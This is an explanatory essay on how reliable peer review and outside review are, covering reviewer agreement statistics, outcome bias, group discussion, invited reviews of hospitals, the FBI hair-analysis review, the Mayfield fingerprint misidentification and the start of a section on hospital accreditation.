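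Hospitals have been slow to change how they do peer review. In a follow-up published in 2013, 300 of the 470 hospitals that Edwards contacted replied, and their median score on his improvement model was 60 out of 100. Hospitals first surveyed in 2007 had gained about six points, while those first surveyed in 2009 had not clearly improved. Edwards also found that doctors now reported their own mistakes and near misses more than rarely, and that hospitals where they did so rated their peer review more highly. A surgeon is much more likely to report herself if she expects the committee to help her fix the problem, so a committee known mainly for punishing people will hear about fewer of the cases it needs to review.

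## How well reviewers agree and how many a case needs

The surgeon who reviewed the gallbladder case gave it a 2, a minor departure from the standard of care. The committee might have closed the file if another reviewer had given it a 1, or restricted the operating surgeon's privileges if the score had been a 3. Researchers have tested how much scores depend on the reviewer by having several doctors review the same records separately.

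### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, but reviewers would agree on many cases even if they guessed. Two people who each call 90% of care acceptable, completely at random, will agree 82% of the time. Kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

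Suppose two surgeons, Adams and Brown, read the same 100 records and say whether medical care harmed the patient.

| | Brown: harm | Brown: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: harm | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Adams: no harm | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 64 of the 100 records. Each found harm in 40, so by chance they would both say "harm" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "no harm" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), for a total chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25, which means their agreement is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

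*An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019) uses a common convention in which a figure from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Researchers often want at least 0.7. Adams and Brown's agreement counts as "fair", which seems generous because they disagree on more than a third of the records.

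*External Validation of a Measurement Tool to Assess Systematic Reviews (AMSTAR)* describes how kappa can also be lower than people expect when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose each surgeon finds harm in only five of the 100 records, and only one record is on both lists. They agree on 92 records, but kappa is just 0.16. For a committee that wants to find harm, kappa is closer to the truth than the 92% is, because the surgeons flagged nine records between them and agreed on only one of those.

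### Thirty doctors and 319 cases

Doctors who review one another's work usually agree about as well as Adams and Brown, or a little better. Strahl and colleagues cite a 1994 meta-analysis by Goldman that found an average weighted kappa of 0.31. (A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as scores of 2 and 3.) They also cite a systematic review of 26 papers by Lilford and colleagues, which found mean kappas from 0.32 to 0.70. Reviewers agreed more when they applied explicit criteria than when they relied on their own judgement. These figures may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish results that show good agreement.

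Reviewers from different professions can agree even less. *Health Care Quality*, from AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, describes a study in which nurses and doctors read the same records and agreed on the quality of care only a little more than chance would predict. A nurse who screens files for a peer review committee may therefore close cases that a doctor would have wanted to read.

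*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) is one of the most detailed tests of how well reviewers agree. The researchers collected 319 reports of patients who had developed a new problem, or got worse, after leaving one of 11 hospitals in Ontario. Thirty doctors, 24 American and six Canadian, read all 319. Each doctor rated whether medical care had caused the problem, on a scale from 1 (no evidence that it had) to 6 (virtually certain). A score of 4 or more counted as an adverse event, or harm caused by care. The doctors had the same training beforehand but could not discuss the cases with each other.

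The median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26. The lowest was −0.07, slightly less agreement than chance would produce, and the highest was 0.62. One doctor found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another found them in 68%. All 30 doctors agreed on only seven cases, all of which they judged not to be caused by care. The most doctors who called any one case an adverse event was 28.

Forster and colleagues could not explain these differences by the doctors' years since medical school, earlier reviewing experience or past lawsuits. With only 30 doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect, but a hospital probably can't pick out its most reliable reviewers from their CVs.

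Earlier studies found better agreement. Forster and colleagues think this is probably because those studies used doctors of similar background and training, while their own 30 doctors came from different institutions and worked far apart. A small hospital that sends a disputed case to whichever outside surgeon is available is probably closer to the second situation.

Kappa measures how well reviewers agree, not how often any one of them is right. Sensitivity is the share of real adverse events that a reviewer recognises, and specificity is the share of other cases that she correctly clears. Calculating them normally requires the true answer to each case, which nobody had, so Forster and colleagues used latent class analysis. This method assumes that every case either is or isn't an adverse event, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. A computer then searches for the number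 of real events and the error rates for each reviewer that best fit the pattern of votes.

In this analysis, a little under half of the cases were real adverse events. The average reviewer had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, but individual sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 and specificity from 0.50 to 0.98. The least sensitive reviewer missed 94% of the adverse events, so a hospital relying on that reviewer alone would have concluded that its care almost never harmed anyone.

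### What a second and third opinion add

We can use these figures and Bayes' rule to calculate how far a committee should trust one reviewer, or several who agree. The rule combines how common adverse events are with how often reviewers judge them correctly.

If 47.6% of cases like the ones in Ontario are real adverse events, 1,000 such cases include 476 real events and 524 other cases. (The paper also gives 46.4%, which hardly changes the results.) An average reviewer correctly flags 64% of the 476, about 305, and wrongly flags 17% of the 524, about 89. Of the 394 cases she flags, 305 are real, so the chance that a flagged case is a real adverse event is 0.77.

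A second reviewer, working independently, will also flag about 195 of the 305 real events but only 15 of the 89 mistakes. When both say yes, the chance is therefore 0.93. A third leaves 125 real events and about three mistakes, or 0.98. For any number of reviewers n who all say yes, the formula is:

chance of a real event = p × sⁿ ÷ [p × sⁿ + (1 − p) × (1 − c)ⁿ]

Here p is the share of cases that are real events, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. Similar arithmetic covers reviewers who disagree.

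| Votes for an adverse event | Chance that it really is one |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.60 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.93 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.07 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.39 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.98 |

Forster and colleagues conclude that being 95% sure requires at least three reviewers who all say yes. If one of the three disagrees, a fourth reviewer can settle the case, because three yes votes out of four also just reach 95%.

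But requiring three votes misses most real events. An average reviewer recognises 64% of them, so three independent reviewers will all recognise only 26%. If two votes out of three are enough, the reviewers will catch about 70%, but around one in nine of their findings will be wrong. The right number of votes depends on what the committee plans to do. One reviewer's opinion seems enough reason to talk to a surgeon about a case, but it is much too little to end her career, since it will be wrong almost a quarter of the time.

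When a single reviewer says that care did not cause the harm, there is a 28% chance that it did. Many committees never look again at a case the first reviewer has cleared, so having a second reviewer read some of these cases would catch mistakes that otherwise go unnoticed.

How many reviewers a case needs also depends on where the cases come from. Nearly half of the Ontario cases were real adverse events, but every case involved a patient who had already got worse. A hospital that reads a random sample of every doctor's charts will find a far smaller share. If the true share were one in ten and the reviewers were as accurate as those in Ontario, a single yes vote would be right only 30% of the time. Three out of three would be right 86% of the time, and it would take four out of four to pass 95%. These figures are illustrative calculations, not results from the study, but the same reasoning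 applies to any random check for rare mistakes.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

These figures all depend on reviewers making mistakes independently. In practice, reviewers may share mistakes because they trained in the same department or because the second read the first one's comments. Copies of the same AI model would probably share mistakes too.

Suppose three reviewers act as one person half the time and independently the other half. This split is made up, but the error rates are those that Forster and colleagues estimated. In 1,000 cases, all three reviewers will say yes to about 215 real events and 46 cases with no real event, so a unanimous yes gives only a 0.82 chance that the event is real. If the reviewers were fully independent, they would all wrongly say yes in three cases.

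By the same arithmetic, two such reviewers who both say yes would also give 0.83, so the third adds nothing. Even if the three act as one only a tenth of the time, their agreement gives 0.93, the same as agreement between two independent reviewers. A hospital should therefore usually give priority to finding a second reviewer with no connection to the first over adding a third or fourth.

The assumption of independence also explains an odd result in the original study. If 14 of the 30 doctors call a case an adverse event, the latent class model puts the chance that it is one above 99%, even though most of the doctors said it wasn't. With 11, the chance is 16%. It is hard to believe that three more votes out of 30 settle the matter. A more natural explanation is that care was partly responsible in many of these cases, and the doctors differed on how responsible it had to be for the case to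 count. Forster and colleagues raise this possibility and say that treating harm from care as all-or-nothing may be a mistake.

### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they all know what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 anaesthetists and 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

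It is often reasonable to treat a bad result as evidence of bad care when the reviewer doesn't know everything the doctor knew. But in experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), some of them about medical decisions, people rated the thinking as worse after a bad outcome even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding. Those who were asked said that the outcome shouldn't count, and then counted it anyway. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

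AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety site, recommends hiding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes. This is difficult in a hospital, where a death is often the reason for the review and the staff have already heard about it. But a committee could send an outside reviewer the gallbladder patient's record only up to the fourth hour and ask what a competent surgeon would have done next. The reviewer might still guess that something went wrong because she was sent the file. Including a few cases that ended well would make guessing harder.

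If a committee tells all its reviewers that the patient died, they may well agree more, because they all lean towards blaming the surgeon. This could raise their kappa while making their judgements worse.

### Talking it over

Many committees deal with disagreement by having the reviewers discuss the case. Discussion could help if one of them missed a page of the record or misread a test result. An experiment published in 2000 tested whether it does. Thirteen doctors did 741 reviews of 95 records, all from patients who had a serious problem linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as kidney failure or too much potassium in the blood. They scored each record alone, discussed it in pairs, and scored it again.

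The researchers then measured reliability by comparing the two doctors in each pair, and by comparing doctors from different pairs who had read the same record. As with kappa, a score of 1 means perfect reliability.

| Question | Same pair, before and after | Different pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? | 0.46, then 0.71 | 0.36, then 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35, then 0.58 | 0.14, then 0.17 |

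After the two doctors in a pair discussed a record, they agreed with each other much more but hardly moved closer to anyone else. Each pair seems to have settled on its own view. If discussion had mainly corrected factual mistakes, different pairs reviewing the same record should have moved towards the same answer. The two members of a pair were closer to each other even before they discussed a record, probably because they had got used to each other's standards.

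A committee that discusses a case until everyone agrees may therefore feel much surer than it should. It can still discuss cases, but each reviewer should write down a score first, and the committee should keep those scores. Without them, nobody can tell whether three reviewers reached the same judgement independently or two of them went along with the third.

The doctors also agreed far less about the quality of care than about whether it had caused the harm. This is a problem for peer review committees, which mostly have to judge quality. In the gallbladder case, nearly any surgeon would accept that the operation led to the bleeding. But the surgeon's privileges depend on whether a competent surgeon would have come back sooner, which is harder to judge.

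### Forms, training and averages

Another approach is to give reviewers a form that breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Germany's public pension insurer, which pays disability pensions, wanted to check the medical reports it uses to decide who can still work. With the insurer's help, Strahl and colleagues wrote a manual with 22 specific questions and one overall question about whether the report's reasoning held together. They tested a draft on 12 doctors, revised it after 215 comments, and gave 19 doctors two days of training. All the doctors then received the same 20 reports.

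After all this work, the doctors' agreement on the overall question was 0.39 on Kendall's W, where 1 again means perfect agreement. The most lenient doctor found no gaps in the reasoning of 83% of the reports, while the strictest found none in only 22%.

The doctors agreed much more on some of the smaller questions than on others. They agreed closely (0.89) about whether a report used the standard cover and back page, but barely (0.09) about whether it had assessed how the person's limitations affected their working life, which is surely closer to the report's purpose. A review can therefore get more consistent answers by asking about less important things. The early hospital inspectors made a similar trade when they checked records and meetings.

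Training may help, but the evidence is weak. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, replaced the informal two-day course with a planned three-day one. Kappa on the overall question was 0.39 for the 26 new reviewers who took it, compared with 0.12 for the earlier group. Percentage agreement was 60% against 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group scored only three reports, and the reports were different, so the second group's may have been easier.

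Averaging several reviewers' scores works more predictably. Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues (2007), in *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, had two specialists separately score the emergency care of 178 very sick or badly injured children at four rural hospitals. A single specialist's total score had a reliability of 0.48, and the average of the two had 0.65. The gain fits a standard formula. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k independent reviewers has a reliability of:

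k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

By this formula, a third specialist would have raised the figure to about 0.73, past the usual target of 0.7. But most published figures for a single reviewer's rating of overall quality are 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.3 a hospital would need six reviewers per case to reach the target, and at 0.2 it would need ten. Few hospitals could use that many reviewers for every case. It is more realistic for the few cases that might end a career, or for a sample used to compare departments.

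Averaging reviewers' judgments doesn't correct a mistake they all make. If all six reviewers know that the child died, the average will still include the bias that comes from knowing it.

### Two committees and the same papers

Scientists also have trouble agreeing when they judge one another's papers. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies and found a mean kappa of 0.17, lower than the usual figures for doctors. Kappa itself may account for part of the low figure. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that other statistics give a better picture, and reports that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed well about which papers to accept but not about which to reject.

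Most of these studies compare individual reviewers, but a group often makes the decision about a paper or a surgeon. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, compared group decisions in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. Each committee collected its own reviews, discussed them and decided which papers to accept.

Both times, the two committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers. Because the committees rejected most papers, many of their rejections would have matched by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them. The observed disagreement of about 25% is a third of the way from there to perfect agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it puts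 whole committees, after discussion, in the same range as pairs of doctors who did not confer.

The committees could have disagreed even if they were careful. If many papers are about equally good and the conference has room for only some of them, small differences in taste will decide which get in. The same is probably true of medical cases near the boundary between a 1 and a 2. A rejected author loses a few months and submits the paper again, but a surgeon who loses her privileges can't start again with a different committee.

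### Agreeing and being right

When a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two reviewers answer it differently, one of them must be wrong. Adams and Brown disagreed on 36 records, so they made at least 36 mistakes between them, an average of at least 18 each. Poor agreement therefore proves that reviewers make mistakes. Both surgeons could also be wrong about the same records, so good agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate.

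The accuracy figures from Ontario have this weakness too. Forster and colleagues had no outside record of the right answers, so a doctor looked accurate if her votes fitted the pattern of everyone else's. If most of the 30 had shared a mistaken belief about a drug's side effects, a doctor who knew better would have got a lower score.

Dharmar and colleagues did look for outside evidence. Two pharmacists separately checked the same children's records for medication errors, such as a wrong dose. Children who had suffered an error had slightly lower quality-of-care scores, as one would hope, but the difference could have been due to chance.

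Forster and colleagues suggest testing doctors on training cases and choosing reviewers from those who do well. Somebody still has to decide the right answers to those cases. In the German training, a panel of experienced doctors had decided them in advance, so the trainees learned to agree with the panel, whether or not it was right. Some answers depend less on opinion. An autopsy on the gallbladder patient could show where she bled from, though not how soon a competent surgeon would have come back.

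## Sending cases to reviewers outside the institution

Surgeons who trained together and work in the same theatre may well make the same mistakes, so a hospital sometimes needs external case review for a useful second opinion. Outside reviewers don't depend on the hospital for their careers, but they can still reach the wrong conclusions if someone else picks the cases or tells them what the first reviewer thought.

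### When a file leaves the building

Some hospitals send a case out because nobody else on the staff knows the field, as at the Montana hospital with only one cancer specialist. Others do so because the colleagues who know the field are the doctor's partners or rivals. According to *Documenting the Peer Review Process*, a hospital's bylaws should require committee members to disclose their personal and business dealings with any doctor they might review. The committee can then find out about a conflict before the review starts, rather than later from the doctor's lawyer.

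Cases can also go unresolved when each specialty reviews them separately. In *Multidisciplinary peer review 'more objective'*, Douglas Elden, chairman of the National Peer Review Corporation, describes what can happen when an operation and its anaesthetic both come into question. The surgeons blame the anaesthetist, the anaesthetists blame the surgeon, and both groups close their files without anyone following up. Elden recommends a single committee drawn from several specialties, which can settle the case itself or send it to outside reviewers.

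The last common reason is a suspected pattern, such as more deaths in a department than national figures would predict, or repeated complaints about a doctor. Someone then has to read many cases, and the doctor's colleagues are a poor choice because they have worked with her for years and either haven't noticed a problem or haven't acted on it.

### From the request to the report

British hospitals can ask for an invited review from one of the medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for each branch of medicine. The Royal College of Physicians has offered these reviews since 1998, and its *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) describes the process.

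The hospital's chief executive or medical director makes the request. The College may turn it down if a regulator is already investigating, if the parties are in court, or if the concerns about a doctor are so serious that the hospital should go straight to the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors.

The hospital and the College then agree terms of reference, which are the questions the reviewers will answer. Narrow terms can make a review nearly useless. If managers at Redding Medical Center had asked outside reviewers whether its heart surgeon operated skilfully, the reviewers might have said yes, but the real question was whether his patients needed surgery. The College's reviewers keep to the agreed terms but can tell the hospital about other dangers they come across.

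A typical team has a chair, two specialists in the field, a lay reviewer and a manager. They declare any conflicts of interest, and the hospital sees their names. If the review concerns a single doctor, she has to agree to take part. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Invited review handbook 2018* (2018) also entitles a surgeon under review to see the documents the hospital gives the reviewers.

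The next step is to choose the cases. The Royal College of Physicians gives an example of ten cases picked at random and five "index" cases, the ones that raised the concern. As far as possible, staff remove the patients' names from the records, and the College's report calls the patients RCP1, RCP2 and so on. This protects the patients' privacy but does little to prevent bias, because the reviewers still know which hospital asked for the review and why, and can usually tell from the record how each patient fared.

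Where possible, at least two reviewers read each record separately. They grade each phase of care from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), using the guidelines in force when the patient was treated. They then meet the chair to agree on final grades. The hospital checks the draft report for factual errors, such as a wrong statistic or name, but can't challenge the conclusions. Once the College issues the report, the hospital decides who else sees it, although the College expects it to share the report with the people interviewed.

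### Advice, orders and lessons

The colleges have no power to make a hospital follow the advice from an invited review, as the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges explains in *A framework of operating principles for managing invited reviews within healthcare* (2022). But if the hospital doesn't deal with an urgent risk to patients, such as a dangerous doctor, the reviewers must report it to a regulator. They also ask for an update on their other recommendations, such as changes to the staff rota, which the Royal College of Physicians does after about six months.

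The Academy wrote the first version of these rules after Bill Kirkup investigated maternity care at Morecambe Bay hospitals in north-west England. In 2015 he criticised the "ad hoc nature and variable quality" of the many outside reviews there. The number of reviews a hospital has commissioned is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

Federal law gives most privately insured American patients the right to a binding independent review when their health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. The insurer may say, for example, that a cancer drug is experimental or that a patient doesn't need another week in hospital. The patient usually has to appeal to the insurer first. If that fails, a doctor with no stake in the case reads the file and decides without deferring to the insurer. If the doctor sides with the patient, the insurer must pay.

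Insurers lose many of these cases. California's Department of Managed Health Care, which runs a large review programme, reported that about seven in ten people who applied in 2023 got the treatment they wanted. That figure includes cases in which the insurer reversed its denial before the reviewer decided.

Confidential enquiries, by contrast, aim to draw general lessons from cases without blaming anyone. The best known began in England and Wales in 1952 and now covers the whole United Kingdom. Hospitals report every death of a woman during pregnancy or soon afterwards. Staff remove the names of the patient, the doctors and the hospital, and a panel of obstetricians, midwives, anaesthetists and other specialists looks for ways better care might have saved her. The enquiry then publishes lessons for the whole country.

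Lessons from these enquiries can change practice. For decades the enquiries had reported deaths from blood clots among pregnant women and new mothers, and had pressed for better prevention. After new national guidelines on prevention, these deaths fell from 41 in 2003–05 to 18 in 2006–08. The numbers are small, and other changes in care may have helped. But a single hospital probably couldn't have spotted the problem from its own one or two deaths.

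| | Invited review | Review of an insurer's denial | Confidential enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The hospital | The patient | It automatically covers every death of a given kind |
| Who must obey | Nobody, but reviewers can go to a regulator | The insurer | Nobody |
| Who can face consequences | The doctor or the hospital | The insurer, which has to pay | Nobody |
| What the public sees | Sometimes a summary | Usually totals, and in California summaries without names | A national report without names |

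A confidential enquiry probably gets franker answers because nobody loses a job over them. But confidentiality also makes it a bad way to stop a dangerous surgeon, who needs to be identified.

### What FBI examiners told juries about hair

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. Between 2009 and 2012, courts in Washington, DC cleared three men convicted partly on this evidence. In Santae Tribble's case, DNA tests showed that none of the hairs were his and that one came from a dog.

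In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department began a large review of old cases with the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people. They concentrated on cases from before 2000 in which an examiner had used hair to link a defendant to a crime, and identified nearly 3,000 that might contain errors, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. The reviewers worked from documents and did not compare the hairs again. Where there had been a trial, they read the transcript to check whether the examiner had claimed more than the science could support. If the defendant had pleaded guilty, they could check only the laboratory report.

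They looked for three kinds of error. The Wisconsin Watch article *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant, which nobody can establish with a microscope. Others gave the jury odds or probabilities that had no scientific basis. The third error was treating experience as a statistic, such as telling jurors how rarely the examiner had seen hairs from two people look the same.

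By April 2015 the reviewers had read more than 500 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner had given evidence against the defendant at trial, and that evidence contained errors in 257 (96%). *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), the joint announcement by the four organisations, also reports that 26 of the 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or a report.

Ordinary peer review would probably have missed this. A peer reviewer asks whether an examiner did what a competent colleague would have done, and nearly all of these examiners' colleagues were doing the same thing. The 268 trials also went back to 1972, about ten a year in courts across the country, so a judge or defence lawyer who saw one had no way to notice the pattern.

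The 96% is the rate of bad testimony. The rate of wrongful convictions must be much lower, since many defendants had other evidence against them. The reviewers had also finished only about a sixth of the cases, so the rate for the rest may have been different.

After a finding of error, the people convicted still had to challenge their convictions in court. The government promised to notify them, and the FBI offered new DNA tests. In federal cases the Justice Department agreed not to argue that a defendant had appealed too late, but state prosecutors could still make that argument. In Massachusetts, a judge ordered a new trial for George Perrot in 2016 because of an FBI examiner's testimony about a single hair. Perrot had spent about 30 years in prison, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

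At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases, according to Biometric Update's *FBI made forensic errors in hair analysis for decades*. The Intercept's *Five Disturbing Things You Didn’t Know About Forensic “Science”* (2015) reports that 14 people in the affected cases had already been executed or died in prison.

### Which cases the reviewers see

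The FBI look-back could produce an error rate because its organisers tried to find every case of a certain kind. Complaints can't provide one because they cover only the decisions people choose to contest. Californians who appeal against their insurers win about seven times in ten, but that doesn't mean insurers wrongly refuse 70% of the claims they deny. KFF, a health policy organisation, has repeatedly found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appeal against fewer than 1% of denials, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most.

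The five index cases in an invited review have the same weakness. The reviewers might find poor care in all five, but the hospital picked them because something had gone wrong. The ten random cases are a better guide to the doctor's usual work, but ten is a small sample. If one in ten of her patients gets poor care, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten random records include none of those patients. If the rate is one in 20, the chance is 60%.

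Reviewers would need to read 59 random records and find nothing wrong to be 95% sure that a doctor's rate of bad cases is below one in 20, even if they recognise every bad case. A clean sample of ten is therefore weak evidence that a doctor is safe.

Random selection also works only if the reviewers, or someone else with no stake in the result, choose the records. A hospital that chooses the ten records itself can leave out the worst, so it should give the reviewers a full list of the doctor's cases and let them choose.

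### The wrong man in the Madrid bombing

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 possible matches. On 19 March an examiner named Green decided that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose print was on the list. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match, and the head of the unit, Michael Wieners, agreed.

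On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and got a negative result. Two days later, staff at the FBI Laboratory told colleagues they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. The same day, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks.

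The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, spent more than a year investigating how four experienced people had made the same mistake. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributed much of the mistake to the prints themselves. Ten details in the blurred print from Madrid roughly matched the positions of details in both Mayfield's and Daoud's prints.

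The size of the search made such a coincidence much more likely. If one finger in ten million were similar enough to fool an examiner, an examiner comparing a print with one suspect's ten fingers would have a one-in-a-million chance of encountering one. A search of 47 million people, roughly the size of the FBI's databases, would turn up about 47 such fingers. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a professional board, told the Inspector General that all but one had started with a computer search.

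Green had marked seven details in the Madrid print before he saw Mayfield's, but his later chart showed 15 matches. Five of the 15 did not exist on Daoud's finger, and none of those five was among the original seven. The Inspector General concluded that Green had worked backwards, seeing details in Mayfield's clear print and then finding them in the blurred Madrid print.

It is harder to establish whether the second and third examiners went wrong because they knew Green's answer. A panel of fingerprint experts assembled by the FBI thought they had, and called the later checks "tainted", but the Inspector General found too little evidence for this. Massey had refused an interview and left no notes, but he didn't depend on Green for promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Moses, who had no colleagues at the FBI to please, reached the same conclusion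 as Massey.

Moses is a weaker counterexample than he seems. He didn't work for the FBI, but he also knew its answer, so his conclusion wasn't independent of the FBI's. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Still, these prints might have fooled an examiner who didn't know the FBI's answer, and the Spanish examiners still disagreed after the FBI had charted its match for them. The Mayfield case alone doesn't prove that knowing the first examiner's answer biases the second examiner.

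The investigators' interviews provide better evidence. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him. He also said that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over the unit in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. It seems more likely that the verifiers were adding very little than that the first examiners were almost never wrong.

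Dror, Charlton and Péron tested the effect in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that he had declared a match years earlier, but told him it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by his original answer. The sample is tiny, but four of the five experts departed from their own earlier judgments of the same prints.

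### Hiding the first answer

Before the Mayfield case, FBI examiners could choose who verified their work. If that person declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick someone else, and nobody had to record it. The Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes what replaced this system.

Examiners must now record what they see in a crime scene print before they look at any suspect's. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so anyone can later see which details they found only after looking at the suspect's print.

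For the riskiest cases, mainly those that rest on a single print, the FBI added blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided. A supervisor chooses someone from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard anything. The supervisor provides unmarked photographs instead of the computer's screen images, which would reveal that the computer had suggested the match.

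A blind verifier could still guess the answer if the laboratory sent out only matches. The FBI's own reviewers had proposed mixing in decoy prints, but staff found these difficult and slow to prepare. The laboratory instead sends out some real cases in which the first examiner ruled the suspect out or couldn't decide. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the first examiner's answer. All of them had also been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had previously been extremely rare.

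The FBI could have gone further. For many identifications, the verifier still knows the first examiner's answer. When two examiners disagree, they first discuss the case, although the Inspector General had suggested giving it to new examiners because one of the original two might persuade the other.

A hospital could copy most of this cheaply by leaving the committee's scores out of the files it sends to outside reviewers, and by including some cases the first reviewer cleared along with those she criticised.

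### Who sees the report

Outside reviewers have little effect if their client can quietly ignore the report. When an invited review finds a risk to patients, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges expects the hospital to publish a summary of why it asked for the review, what the reviewers concluded and what it has done since. But the hospital writes the summary and can cite confidentiality or legal advice as a reason to leave things out.

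The Academy's partial remedy is for the colleges to tell regulators, about twice a year, which organisations have had reviews. An inspector who knows that a report exists can ask to see it. A stronger rule would require the hospital to promise, before the review starts, to publish a summary written by the reviewers. The hospital would then be committed before it knew whether the findings were embarrassing.

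Publication doesn't have to expose patients or staff. The confidential enquiries have published their findings without names for decades, and the organisations behind the hair review announced error rates for the laboratory as a whole when the review was only partly finished.

### The objection that outsiders don't know the place

Doctors under review often say that an outsider can't understand their hospital. A specialist from a large teaching hospital may criticise a doctor at a smaller one for waiting until morning for a scan, without knowing that the smaller hospital has nobody to operate the scanner at night. An AI company could make a similar objection to outsiders who read its incident logs.

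The objection is partly right, and the colleges try to address it. The Royal College of Physicians tries to find reviewers from hospitals of a similar size. It asks for staff lists, rotas and local protocols before the visit, and the reviewers interview nurses and junior doctors as well as the consultants. People who read only the records would miss much of this local context. In the gallbladder case, they might never have learned that the ward phoned the surgeon late.

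Many cases can be judged without special knowledge of the hospital or even the specialty. Robert Thompson, who chaired a peer review committee at a large hospital in Ohio, says in *Multidisciplinary peer review 'more objective'* that much substandard care comes from a lack of attention to everyday detail. A doctor from anywhere can see that nobody acted on a falling blood pressure for six hours. Local knowledge is more useful for explaining why it happened and working out how to prevent it.

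Local knowledge can also mislead. By the time the Spanish laboratory disagreed, the FBI's examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, neither of which they needed to know to compare two fingerprints. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have caught its mistake if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertisements.

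Reviewers can benefit from local knowledge with less of the risk if they receive it after they have graded the case. An outside surgeon would first read the record and write down a grade. The hospital would then tell her about the missing scanner operator or the late phone call, and she could change the grade if the explanation was good, as long as she recorded why. If the hospital's explanations change nearly every grade, someone should investigate them.

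## How an accreditation board inspects an institution

In the gallbladder case, the nurses waited until the fourth hour to phone the surgeon. A peer review committee or an outside surgeon might notice this, but both mainly judge doctors. Accreditation inspectors look at the institution itself, including how a hospital trains its nurses, stores its drugs and maintains its fire doors.

### Why hospitals volunteer

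Accreditation is voluntary for American hospitals, but most want it because of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety rules, the Conditions of Participation. A hospital can let state inspectors check that it meets them, or pay a private accreditor to check instead.

The accreditor needs approval from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. If an approved accreditor passes a hospital, CMS "deems" the hospital to have met Medicare's conditions. The accreditation behind this deemed status lasts up to three years, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) reports that about three-quarters of hospitals choose this route and that the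 Joint Commission has more than 80% of the market.

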